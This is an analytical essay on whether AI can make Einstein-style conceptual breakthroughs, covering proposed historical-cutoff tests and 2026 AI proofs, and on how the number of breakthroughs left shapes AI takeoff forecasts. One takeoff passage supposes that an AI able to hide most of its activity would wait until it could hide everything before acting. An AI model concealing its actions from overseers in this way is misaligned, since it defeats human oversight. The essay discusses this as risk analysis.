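The cutoff date matters a great deal, because Einstein had published part of his idea by 1911.

| Step towards general relativity | Year | With a 1911 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ricci and Levi-Civita's survey of the geometry he would need | 1901 | In the training data |
| Gravity and acceleration are equivalent | 1907 | In the training data |
| Gravity bends light and slows clocks | 1907 | In the training data |
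| Gravity is the geometry of space and time | 1912 | Left to find |
| The final field equations | 1915 | Left to find |

Hassabis's test therefore covers the move to geometry and the search for equations, but not the equivalence principle, the leap people most admire Einstein for. For the test to include that leap, the data would have to stop in 1906. But other physicists in 1906 thought Newton's theory needed at most a repair, so anyone who asked the system for a new theory of gravity would already have told it where to look. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version of Hassabis's test that supplies only observations from before relativity and the requirement that the theory be consistent.

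### The full protocol

David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a general protocol in May 2026, meant for any transformative discovery. It has four stages:

1. The developers give a testing team the system's architecture, specification and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The system can train on this collection and return to it during the test. Testers check that its training included no other knowledge. The committee may also supply simulations of the physical world, for systems with a real or virtual body.
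3. The testing team tells the system which unsolved problems scientists faced at the time.
4. A team of experts acts as a research assistant. If the system asks for the result of an experiment that was possible in that period, the team supplies it. If the experiment was not possible, the system can design another, and the team has to carry it out.

The run ends when the system reports success, keeps returning a wrong answer or stops trying. Examiners then verify the answer formally and compare it with the historical one. To pass, the answer must be formally equivalent to the original or better.

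Hints are most likely to slip in at the third stage. Benrimoh and his co-authors warn testers not to highlight facts that only hindsight shows to be crucial, but their own example does this. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured time dilation in 1905, and it is a consequence of the theory, so the question gives away much of the answer.

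The research assistant could also help too much. The failed eclipse expedition of 1914 shows that measuring the bending of starlight was possible at the time, so the assistant would have to supply the result. With that one number, Einstein would have known in 1913 that his equations were wrong.

The rule for ending a run would have disqualified Einstein, because he insisted on incorrect equations in 1913, two years before he found the correct ones. The rule about formal equivalence is too lenient, at least for special relativity. Lorentz's theory used the same transformations as Einstein's, so a formal comparison could pass a system that kept the ether and missed Einstein's new idea about time.

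The five authors deliberately leave the technical details to historians of science, AI experts and leading scientists in the relevant field. They do not specify how much time and computing power the system gets, who picks the experts and the discoveries, how to decide whether an answer matches, or how many discoveries a system must reproduce to pass. They also concede that keeping later knowledge out of the data will be hard. A single book from 1890, scanned with a preface from 1950, could spoil a test. They suggest that a system that passes should then take a second kind of test, in which it gets all current knowledge and has to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field.

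### What people have tried

Nobody has run the full protocol, but researchers have tried smaller experiments. Michael Hla trained a language model only on text from before 1900, which predates both relativity and quantum theory. The 13-billion-parameter model talkie learned from text written before 1931. It can't be tested on relativity, which it could recall from that text, but it can be tested on later discoveries such as Alan Turing's theory of computation (1936) and nuclear fission (1938).

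If a small historical model fails to find relativity, we learn very little about frontier models. Suppose a model of this size would fail 999 times in 1,000 even if a much larger one trained in the same way would succeed. Its failure then lowers the larger model's odds of success by only a tenth of a percent. A sensible control would be to give the small model exercises that physics students of 1900 could do. If it can't do those, we learn nothing about conceptual leaps from its failure to find relativity.

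Developers also can't just train a bigger historical model, because the supply of old text is limited. Current models get much of their ability from later training on examples by modern experts and thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check. A fair historical model would need the same kind of training based entirely on old material, and whoever wrote it would have to keep out modern ideas.

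Two other projects avoid the shortage of old text. AInstein disguises research problems so that a model can't just match them to a published solution, though the model may still recognize them. ARIA instead uses invented worlds with hidden laws that no text describes, an approach Shalyt and colleagues also recommend. Invented worlds eliminate leaks, but whoever builds the world also decides what kinds of law it can have. A system could find the law by trying equations of familiar kinds, whereas Einstein had to rethink what kind of thing gravity was.

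### The case that language models can't make the leap

Since the experiments settle so little, most of the debate rests on arguments about what discovery requires. In a letter of 1952 to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical steps from the axioms to statements that experience can test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models can manage everything except the jump. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, borrows three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Take the rule that wet iron rusts:

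- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. This iron gate got wet, so it will rust.
- **Induction** goes from many cases and results to a rule. All the iron gates that got wet have rusted, so wet iron rusts.
- **Abduction** goes from a surprising result to an explanation. The gate has rusted, so it probably got wet.

Models learn from text by induction, and they are also very good at deduction. Zahavy grants that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might even find his 1913 mistake by checking which of his requirements conflicted. But he argues that induction could not have produced those assumptions, because Newton's theory left almost no error to learn from. Experiments had confirmed that inertial and gravitational mass were equal to about one part in a billion, and the only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers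 had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system trying to compress the data would probably have added the planet and kept Newton's theory. Zahavy thinks Einstein arrived at his assumptions by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that an AI would therefore need a world model, a simulated environment in which it can act and see what happens.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had made a related argument in 2025. He said that training makes models into excellent students, who answer questions that already have answers, while a great scientist asks a question that goes against what everyone has learned. Shalyt and colleagues agree that asking the question is the hard part. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions (category A), new equations or laws (B) and new principles or mathematical frameworks (C), and find no AI discovery in category C. They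 think AI is creative enough, since "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", but lacks the judgement to tell which of many strange ideas are worth years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from, and training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field.

Shalyt and colleagues also point to a trend from early programs such as BACON, which searched for explicit equations, to today's best-known systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, which predict very accurately without offering a theory. This is weaker evidence than the missing category C because, as they acknowledge, the trend reflects what people chose to build, and a weather service needs accurate forecasts more than a new theory.

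Zahavy's argument relies on the term "abduction", which is too broad. Inferring that the gate got wet is abduction, but so is a doctor's diagnosis or a programmer's guess about the cause of a bug, and language models make such inferences all the time. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the supposed limit "debated" because laboratories have confirmed predictions from hypotheses that the AI system Co-Scientist generated. Those results count against the claim that models can't do abduction at all, but not against the narrower claim Zahavy needs, which is that models can't invent a new rule of the kind Einstein did.

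The history supports Zahavy's narrower claim less than it seems to, because Einstein did have errors to work from. Newton's theory contradicted special relativity, and Zahavy accepts that an AI could find that contradiction. A system that searches for inconsistencies might also find that the obvious fixes conflict with Galileo's law of falling bodies. Einstein also had Mercury's orbit in mind from the start.

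Nordström's rival theory is better evidence for Zahavy's view, because it was simpler than Einstein's and the measurements available in 1913 did not rule it out. A careful machine that selected the simplest adequate theory would have selected Nordström's. The examiners would have failed it, even though it would have reasoned as well as most leading physicists.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) disputes the diagnosis and traces abduction to results that a system literally "cannot afford to leave unexplained". Einstein fits this account poorly, because the conflict with Galileo was too small to measure and his colleagues ignored it without consequence. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) disagrees with Zahavy about world models. If systems trained mainly on language keep making discoveries, scientific reasoning may not depend on an explicit world model.

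*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes a training-data cutoff of 1905 and argues that current models probably would not find special relativity, because they recombine what they have read and the theory required abandoning existing concepts. Special relativity is a poor example, because Lorentz and Poincaré had already come so close that recombining existing work would have produced most of the theory.

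### Did the proofs of 2026 need new concepts?

Between May and November 2026, AI settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics. In Zahavy's terms, every proof is a deduction, so none of these proofs can directly refute his view. He also says his proposal for world models applies only to the physical sciences. But he considers the jump necessary in every field, and a mathematician who invents a new kind of object to prove an old theorem has done something close to it. The proofs therefore bear on his view if they contained such inventions.

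The early results look inventive on a small scale. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It used algebraic number theory, a surprising tool for a geometry problem. The number theorist Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quoted in its announcement, credited AI with "original ingenious ideas", according to Physics World. In July Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that functions of a certain type also work in reverse, as The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* explains. Shalyt and colleagues note that the construction was hard to understand at first, and that others later explained it geometrically and generalised it. In August Claude made progress on the function that governs the distribution of prime numbers.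 The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in the mathematical sense. The AI's ideas are harder to separate from other people's in this case. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved by 2023 that the related Euler equations can also develop a singularity if a complicated outside force acts on the fluid. Their proof, as Quanta Magazine describes, adds together infinitely many well-behaved layers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof, and a dispute followed about who had contributed what.

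On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of proofs at once, including one of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Mathematicians have studied this major result closely enough to say firmly that it needed no new concepts, although they had long expected that a proof would (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

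Six weeks later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, which had been open since 1859. They released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that several independent checkers had accepted it by the next day.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The hypothesis says that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. A zero to the right of that line would make certain sums over the primes up to x rise well above the square root of x. The hard estimate shows that the sums don't do this in stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. Such a zero would have to affect the sums within these stretches, so there isn't one, and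 the symmetry of the function rules out zeros on the other side.

The estimate relies on tools that number theorists already had, including theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. But it uses a strangely large number of these lifts. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's proof of a similar theorem in another setting. Stepanov's method counts certain points with multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Claude suggested using a chain of about √x theta lifts (a million when x is a trillion), each standing in for one extra degree of multiplicity.

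Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, leans towards the view that the proof came from a very deep search rather than a new concept. He compares the approach to the chess computer Deep Blue, which won by looking further ahead than any person could, and reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. Yates compares it to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that went against centuries of human intuition. Both comparisons may be right. Einstein took his geometry from other people and spent almost three years on wrong equations, so borrowed tools and a long search don't show that an advance lacks a new idea. A better sign of a new idea is whether mathematicians come to describe the primes in terms they didn't have before, which takes time.

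Mathematicians have so far had only two weeks to study the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who said after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao (2026) ranked that day's three results by how well people had digested them in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and put this one last. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that builds on an earlier simplification of the proof and an exposition of it, but it leaves out a key arithmetic bound that belongs to the hard part. Williams (2026) reasonably concludes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that nobody can yet say whether the proof contains ideas useful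 elsewhere.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and argue that it isn't a proof at all, because a proof should give people insight. Their definition doesn't make the theorem less certain, but they have a point about concepts, because an idea nobody has extracted from 17 million lines can't yet change how anyone thinks.

The proof also had a human author, Alpöge, who says he set out to combine two quite different ideas and guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. So even if the proof turns out to contain a great new concept, it won't be clear evidence that an AI can find one alone. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

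The present evidence from 2026 shows AI finding distant and sometimes ingenious connections between known ideas. By Shalyt and colleagues' scheme, most of these results belong in category A. Even so, they weaken the argument that the hardest problems must wait for a conceptual revolution. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis probably needed either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two unconnected areas. The second possibility now looks closer to the truth, and the connection came about 24 years before the date he had suggested in the autumn. Perhaps the known tools seemed too weak after 160 years of failure only because nobody had been able to try enough combinations of them. The successes can't show that this is true of every problem, though, because any problems that do need new concepts are the ones AI would have left unsolved.

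### Does the test measure the right thing?

Almost no human would pass an Einstein test. Thousands of physicists had the same information as Einstein in 1907, but none of the others started on the theory. Nearly every Nobel laureate would fail the test, so we can't use it to decide whether an AI has reached human level, even at physics.

A pass would also be easy to overrate, because an AI can try many times. If a system has a one in a thousand chance of finding general relativity on each run, it has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in a thousand runs. The examiners would recognise the right answer because they already know it. In real research nobody knows the answer in advance, so somebody would have to pick the one good theory out of a thousand that the system presents confidently. Shalyt and colleagues say AI lacks this judgement. Examiners should therefore mark only the answer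 the system itself selects.

A system does not need to pass an Einstein test to change the world, just as Newcomen did not need a theory of heat to build his steam engine. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. If he is right, AI could transform the economy while still failing every Einstein test. General relativity was harder to test, and a machine that proposed it would have had to wait for an eclipse, as Einstein did.

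The test is more useful for distinguishing two explanations for why AI has produced no successor to general relativity. The first is that AI can't invent principles. The second, which Shalyt and colleagues raise, is that there may be no simple, testable theories left to find. A system that rediscovered several old theories but found no new ones would support the second.

Measuring how many hints a system needs, instead of giving a single verdict, would be even more informative. Testers could start with the literature of 1906 and a request to look for problems in physics. If that failed, they could ask for a theory of gravity, then supply the equivalence principle, then the idea that gravity is geometry. Zahavy already grants that a system could succeed with all of these hints, but success with none would prove him wrong. A drop in the number of hints needed would show progress long before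 anyone could claim a pass.

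## How does the need for fundamental breakthroughs change predictions of takeoff?

If no new principles are needed, an AI that can't invent them could still advance the field far past human ability. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs away, each about as big as the transformer. Zero and two lead to very different forecasts, but whether takeoff is sudden also depends on how much each breakthrough improves AI when it arrives, and on whether AI can make the breakthroughs itself.

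### How long is the wait?

Suppose that n breakthroughs remain, that they come one after another, and that they arrive at random at a steady rate of λ a year. The average wait for each is 1/λ years, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is also 1/λ. The averages add up. The errors partly cancel, so only their squares add up, which gives

average wait = n/λ

typical error = √n/λ

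The error as a fraction of the wait is 1/√n, where n is the number of breakthroughs. This fraction shrinks as n grows, even if the average wait stays the same.

| Breakthroughs left | Arrivals per year | Average wait | Typical error | Chance of waiting less than 1 year | Chance of waiting more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 years | 5 years | 18% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 0.9% | 4% |
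| 25 | 5 | 5 years | 1 year | Practically zero | 0.003% |

When many small breakthroughs are needed, forecasters can also measure progress by counting them. In the last row, about fifteen will have arrived after three years, and roughly two years will remain. In the first row, forecasters learn nothing from three years without a result, and the expected wait is still five years. A field that needs one insight can therefore look stalled until that insight arrives.

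The model understates forecasting error because it assumes that forecasters know n, the number of breakthroughs needed. If zero, one and two breakthroughs are equally likely, and each takes five years on average, the expected wait is again five years, but the typical error rises to about 6.5 years and there is a one in three chance of no wait at all. Researchers may also look for all the breakthroughs at once, in which case the date depends on the slowest one. Twenty-five breakthroughs with an expected total wait of five years then give a typical error of about 1.7 years instead of 1.

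If progress depends on a few insights, the date of takeoff is hard to forecast, but takeoff would be sudden only if an insight brought a large gain at once. Suppose AI has to become a million times as efficient. One insight might provide the whole gain at once, whereas each of 25 equal steps would multiply efficiency by only about 1.7. But a single insight can also start with a modest gain that grows for years, as the transformer's did. People would have time to react to such an advance, even if they could not predict its date.

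### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. In 2011 they debated it live at the trading firm Jane Street, an event mentioned in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026). Yudkowsky thought that intelligence rests on a few deep principles, and that a small team that found the last of them could build a system that improved itself and left everybody else behind.

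Hanson thought of intelligence as a huge stock of particular knowledge and tools, which many people have to gather. Most of the value in other technologies has come from many small refinements, and he saw no reason for AI to differ. Teams also buy and copy most of what they use, so one team's progress depends on everyone else's. In the model's terms, Hanson expected a very large n with small jumps, and Yudkowsky expected a small n with at least one enormous jump. Hanson later added an argument from citations. A few papers get most of the citations in AI, but the same is true in other fields, so AI research doesn't look unusually lumpy. Citations measure credit, though, so they are weak evidence about jumps in ability.

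The history since 2008 partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A few general methods for training networks have achieved far more than any attempt to enter knowledge by hand, which favours Yudkowsky. But those methods needed a huge amount of human writing, better data has improved small models more than better designs have, and several companies have stayed within months of one another. These facts are closer to what Hanson described.

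Other technologies give a rough idea of how common large jumps are. A list copied in *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* rates aviation as a big discontinuity because of the Wright brothers, cryptography as a plausible medium one because of the one-time pad, and the bicycle as a small one. Ceramics and film probably had none. These are one person's judgements, but they suggest that jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

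### Christiano's smooth takeoff

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" defines slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, almost Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth on record.

The definition makes sense only if the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. If it only had to end before the one-year doubling ended, nearly any growing economy would pass, because it would also have grown somewhat in the three years before the one-year doubling. A perfectly smooth path would leave little time between the two. On the simplest hyperbolic curve, with k = 1, the four-year doubling ends just two years before the one-year doubling begins.

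Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and would already transform the world, so the final step would happen in a world that was changing fast. In a live commentary in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that the slightly worse AI will come first but denies that the rest follows, because a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights needn't have 95% of the later system's ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo added few innovations to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. No earlier paper with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas produced a currency with a tenth as many transactions. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology, but they have had far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet.

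Takeoff can also be sudden because AI crosses a threshold that has little to do with insight. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was very nearly critical an hour before it went critical, and its builders needed no new idea for the last hour. Similarly, an AI that could conceal 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could conceal everything before acting. Delays elsewhere can also limit the effect of faster AI work. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of the time. For these reasons Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, which would count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's definition.

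Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try hard to make AI useful, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He argued that a modest number of genes let people master fields that none of their ancestors had faced, so similar jumps in ability must exist among the possible designs.

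Yudkowsky is right that such thresholds exist, but this doesn't show that AI developers will cross one in a single step. Chimpanzees are cousins of humans, not their ancestors. The species in between made stone tools for more than two million years and then died out, so the transition looks more abrupt today than it was. However, those species had little effect on the planet, which supports Yudkowsky's view that ability can build up long before its effects do.

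### How much do big industries change the odds?

Christiano explains cases such as the Wright brothers by arguing that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that large rewards attract many people to do that work. In a follow-up discussion, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues contrast this with the idea of a "secret", an important fact that few people know. Christiano thinks a handful of people built the first aeroplanes because aeroplanes were not yet worth much. By the time they mattered economically, an industry had spent decades improving them.

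Yudkowsky agrees that much work is often necessary but says that Christiano's argument needs three more premises: that building AGI costs something like $100 billion, that several parties invest $10 billion first, and that those earlier investments pay off because progress has no large thresholds. The first two now look sound, since companies have spent far more than that on AI. The third is still open, and whether takeoff is smooth depends on it.

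Later in the discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that if about one technology in twenty has had a sudden large effect, he would start with a 5% chance that AI will too, and change that estimate only for a good reason, such as a new kind of mechanism. Nobody who knew only gunpowder, for example, could have guessed the power of nuclear weapons, because splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Shah doesn't see general intelligence as a new mechanism of that sort, and thinks it may be ordinary AI on a larger scale.

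Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that the history of steam engines and telescopes is nearly irrelevant. He argues that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans, so we should reason from that case. He compares using the record of all technologies to entering a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. This is a good reason for an estimate above 5%, but one example is weak evidence about how quickly the change happens. Since 2021, larger versions of known kinds of network have also learned to do much of what Bensinger had in mind, including advanced mathematics, which makes Shah's view more plausible.

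AI revenue provides another test of how fast takeoff will be. In 2023 Christiano supposed that believers in fast takeoff would spread their guesses evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10 million and $10 trillion of yearly AI revenue before takeoff. Each tenfold rise in revenue without takeoff then rules out a sixth of that range. In total, reaching $1 billion shifts the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5, $10 billion by 2 and $100 billion by 3.

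Steven Byrnes objected that he had never made such a guess. His belief in fast takeoff is about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and it has no implications for sales of language models, just as the conservation of energy has none for the half-life of tritium. The objection is fair while AI remains a modest part of the economy. But if language models transformed the economy by themselves before his breakthrough arrived, Christiano would have been right about takeoff. Someone who is already confident should remain so even if the evidence shifts the odds by a factor of two or three.

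By November 2026 the two sides had moved closer on dates. Christiano estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also told Patel that there was "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). In context he was talking about how well people would manage the change, not about the curve of world output.

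But his forecast does raise a problem for his old definition. Suppose superintelligence arrived late in 2027 and world output doubled during 2028. The takeoff would be slow only if output had already doubled over the four years to the end of 2027. If output grew about 3% a year from 2024 to 2026, it would have to grow by 83% in 2027. So either superintelligence would take some years to affect output that much, or the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own definition, without needing a fundamental breakthrough.

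### A new kind of AI

Byrnes's "Foom and Doom" (2025) describes the clearest case in which one insight leads to a fast takeoff. He expects that language models will level off before superintelligence, and that somebody will then find a different kind of AI that learns more as a brain does. Once it produces anything impressive, Byrnes thinks superintelligence might be only zero to thirty person-years of research away, and might need so little computing power that a small group could build it.

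Byrnes holds this view because he distinguishes knowing how to do many things from being able to work out things one doesn't know. Language models have absorbed an enormous number of human concepts and are very good at combining them. A person can also invent a new concept, notice where it conflicts with older beliefs, and build on the result for years. Byrnes thinks language models can do a little of this but go wrong if they have to repeat it indefinitely. A system that could repeat it reliably would keep learning until it far surpassed people. The human brain suggests that the method is compact, because people went from stone tools to spacecraft without a new kind of brain.

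Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, estimated in the essay's comments a chance of about 3% that a team with fewer than 32 H100 chips would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group built powerful AI. He argued that new methods usually work badly at first, and that developers usually reach an ability with a lot of compute before they can reach it with a little. He also counted the huge investment in AI as mild evidence against Byrnes's view, by about two to one.

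Greenblatt estimated about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress (roughly a 400-fold gain in effective compute) before AI fully automates AI research, and a 20% chance of one at some point before extreme superintelligence. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a similar gain from the transformer by 2023, so such a jump would be about as large as the transformer's gain but would come all at once instead of over six years.

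He also described how takeoff could be rapid without a great insight. He estimated that a tenfold increase in effective compute currently raises a model's ability by about one standard deviation of human ability, while scaling up a human brain tenfold might raise it by four. If AI began to gain four to six standard deviations from each tenfold increase, ordinary improvements would take it across the human range within months, or perhaps weeks.

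A commenter in another forum discussion gave a "maybe like 10%" chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough, developed over about a month, leads to very powerful AI from a starting point well below that level. The same commenter gave about 40% to a milder version, in which a new method less than a year old has made progress much faster by the time very powerful AI emerges. Reasoning models were the precedent for gradual change, because OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023 and released the first product ten months later.

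The discussion began with an argument that general intelligence would arrive abruptly. Current models already contain far more knowledge than any person, hold more in working memory and process information faster. If one ingredient of general intelligence is missing, the first system to include it would have all these advantages from the start, so even a clumsy early version might outperform every human.

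This argument works well for an ingredient that developers can add to existing models, such as a better way to remember, but less well for the kind of replacement Byrnes describes. A new design would not start with what language models have learned, although it could read quickly and use a language model as a tool. So a more fundamental breakthrough may lead to a less sudden takeoff, because developers could reuse less of the old system.

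### How many breakthroughs do experts think remain?

Few experts give a number, but most say what they think is missing.

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away. He listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, more consistent performance and the ability to invent hypotheses as missing pieces. Developing all five in about four years means one every ten months or so. In the simple model the typical error is then almost two years, so a range of two to six years would reflect the uncertainty better than three to five. Reasoning has since improved greatly, while lasting memory of experience has improved much less.

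In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train AI across many chips. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would become more valuable as execution gets easier.

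*beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement would require a fundamental breakthrough only to be fast. Without one, language models could fully automate the training of their successors, but they would learn deep skills only as fast as developers release new models, every few weeks or months, even though they write about a hundred times as fast as people. A breakthrough that let models learn deeply while they work would remove that delay.

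| Who | What is missing | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Advances the size of the transformer | 0 to 2 |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | Reasoning, planning, memory, new hypotheses, consistency | About 5 when he spoke |
| Byrnes, 2025 | A different kind of AI | At least 1, with a very large jump |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Perhaps nothing: 65% that language models with further training reach AGI, if it comes before 2035 | Probably 0 |
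| *beliefs and position mid 2026* | Deep learning during use | 0 for slow self-improvement, at least 1 for fast |
| Lambert, October 2026 | Ideas that change the nature of models | Some |
| Patel, November 2026 | Many improvements that need little new theory | Many small ones |

These counts are hard to compare because the unit varies, and even "the size of the transformer" is ambiguous. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer provided 23% of the gain in efficiency since its publication, which means researchers have since found other improvements worth more than three transformers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain from 2012 to 2023 to the transformer, which leaves less than half a transformer's worth for everything else. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, AI may already have had the two breakthroughs in Yudkowsky's guess.

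Forum commenters expect growth in compute to slow around 2030, when companies run short of money or chip factories. If language models still can't automate AI research a few years after that, the case that a fundamental breakthrough is needed will be much stronger than it is now.

### Could AI make the breakthroughs itself?

Patel argues that AI will improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel agrees, but concludes that AI may not need those abilities to make breakthroughs, since the model solved the problem without them.

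On Patel's account, fundamental breakthroughs would matter even less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding as well as settled conjectures, whereas AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and deep learning has needed little new theory in fifteen years. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many had already seen what attention could do. Persistence and wide reading, which AI has in abundance, would have been enough to invent it.

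Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define progress before an AI can pursue it. Wu thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning a vague aim into a measure that nobody can game. In a follow-up, Patel suggests several measures, including loss on unseen text and how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. Good learning methods tend to be useful beyond their original purpose. Researchers built the transformer for translation and first tried reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and both turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

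The video game test is a good choice because it targets an ability that current models lack. But checking an idea in AI is much slower and more expensive than checking a mathematical proof. A program can verify a proof on modest hardware, but showing that an AI method works at large scale requires a large training run. Small trials are an imperfect substitute, especially for methods such as reasoning training that may do nothing in a small model.

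The arrival model shows what Patel and Lambert disagree about. Suppose 24 routine improvements and one deep insight remain. People make five routine improvements a year and need five years on average for the insight, so the total wait averages 9.8 years, give or take 5.1. Now suppose AI does the routine work ten times as fast.

| What AI speeds up tenfold | Average wait | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
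| Nothing | 9.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Routine improvements only | 5.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Everything | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |

In the second row, the date is much closer but hardly any easier to predict. As a share of the expected wait, the error rises from about half to nearly all. AI would take over most research, and then a pause of unknown length would follow. In the third row, there is no time for such a pause. Lambert's view leads to the second row if superintelligence needs a new idea, and Patel's leads to the third row or to a case where no deep insight is left to find.

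Evidence about how much AI already contributes can't yet separate the two. Patel quotes Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Cotra notes that Anthropic has told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for a dramatic speed-up, defined as progress at least twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. These figures measure the amount of work and its overall pace, but a record of who proposed each important idea would be more informative.

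### When better ideas need bigger computers

The model's assumption of a steady rate of discovery fails for scale-dependent innovations, because they become more useful and easier to notice as compute grows. Forethought works out how this affects a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

The experiments on the transformer imply that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling every seven months, when compute grows as it did over that period. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain is only 155-fold, a doubling every thirteen months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the transformer, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would have seen one large jump and then very little improvement for years. This suggests that a software explosion would be slower, and its timing harder to forecast, than the usual figures imply. However, these estimates cover only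 pretraining and leave out better data and reasoning training.

Forethought also sees a case for the opposite conclusion. Each increase in compute may make new methods possible, and nobody knows how many or how useful they will be. If companies first built up to training runs of 10³² operations, AI researchers might find methods that they could not have found at 10²⁷. Similarly, the human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain, but it can do things that no smaller one can. Some methods may also lose their value with scale, as one study found for data filtering. Past progress would then be a poor guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower.

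The argument does not establish how large a software explosion would be, but it suggests that one would be most dangerous after a long build-up of compute. Such an explosion could draw on methods that researchers had not had time to explore, so it could be larger than one that started today. It would also need less brilliance, because the better methods would be easier to notice. For the same reason, Forethought doubts that governments could let training runs grow while keeping researchers from finding better methods. But a cap on the size of training runs would be more robust than people thought.

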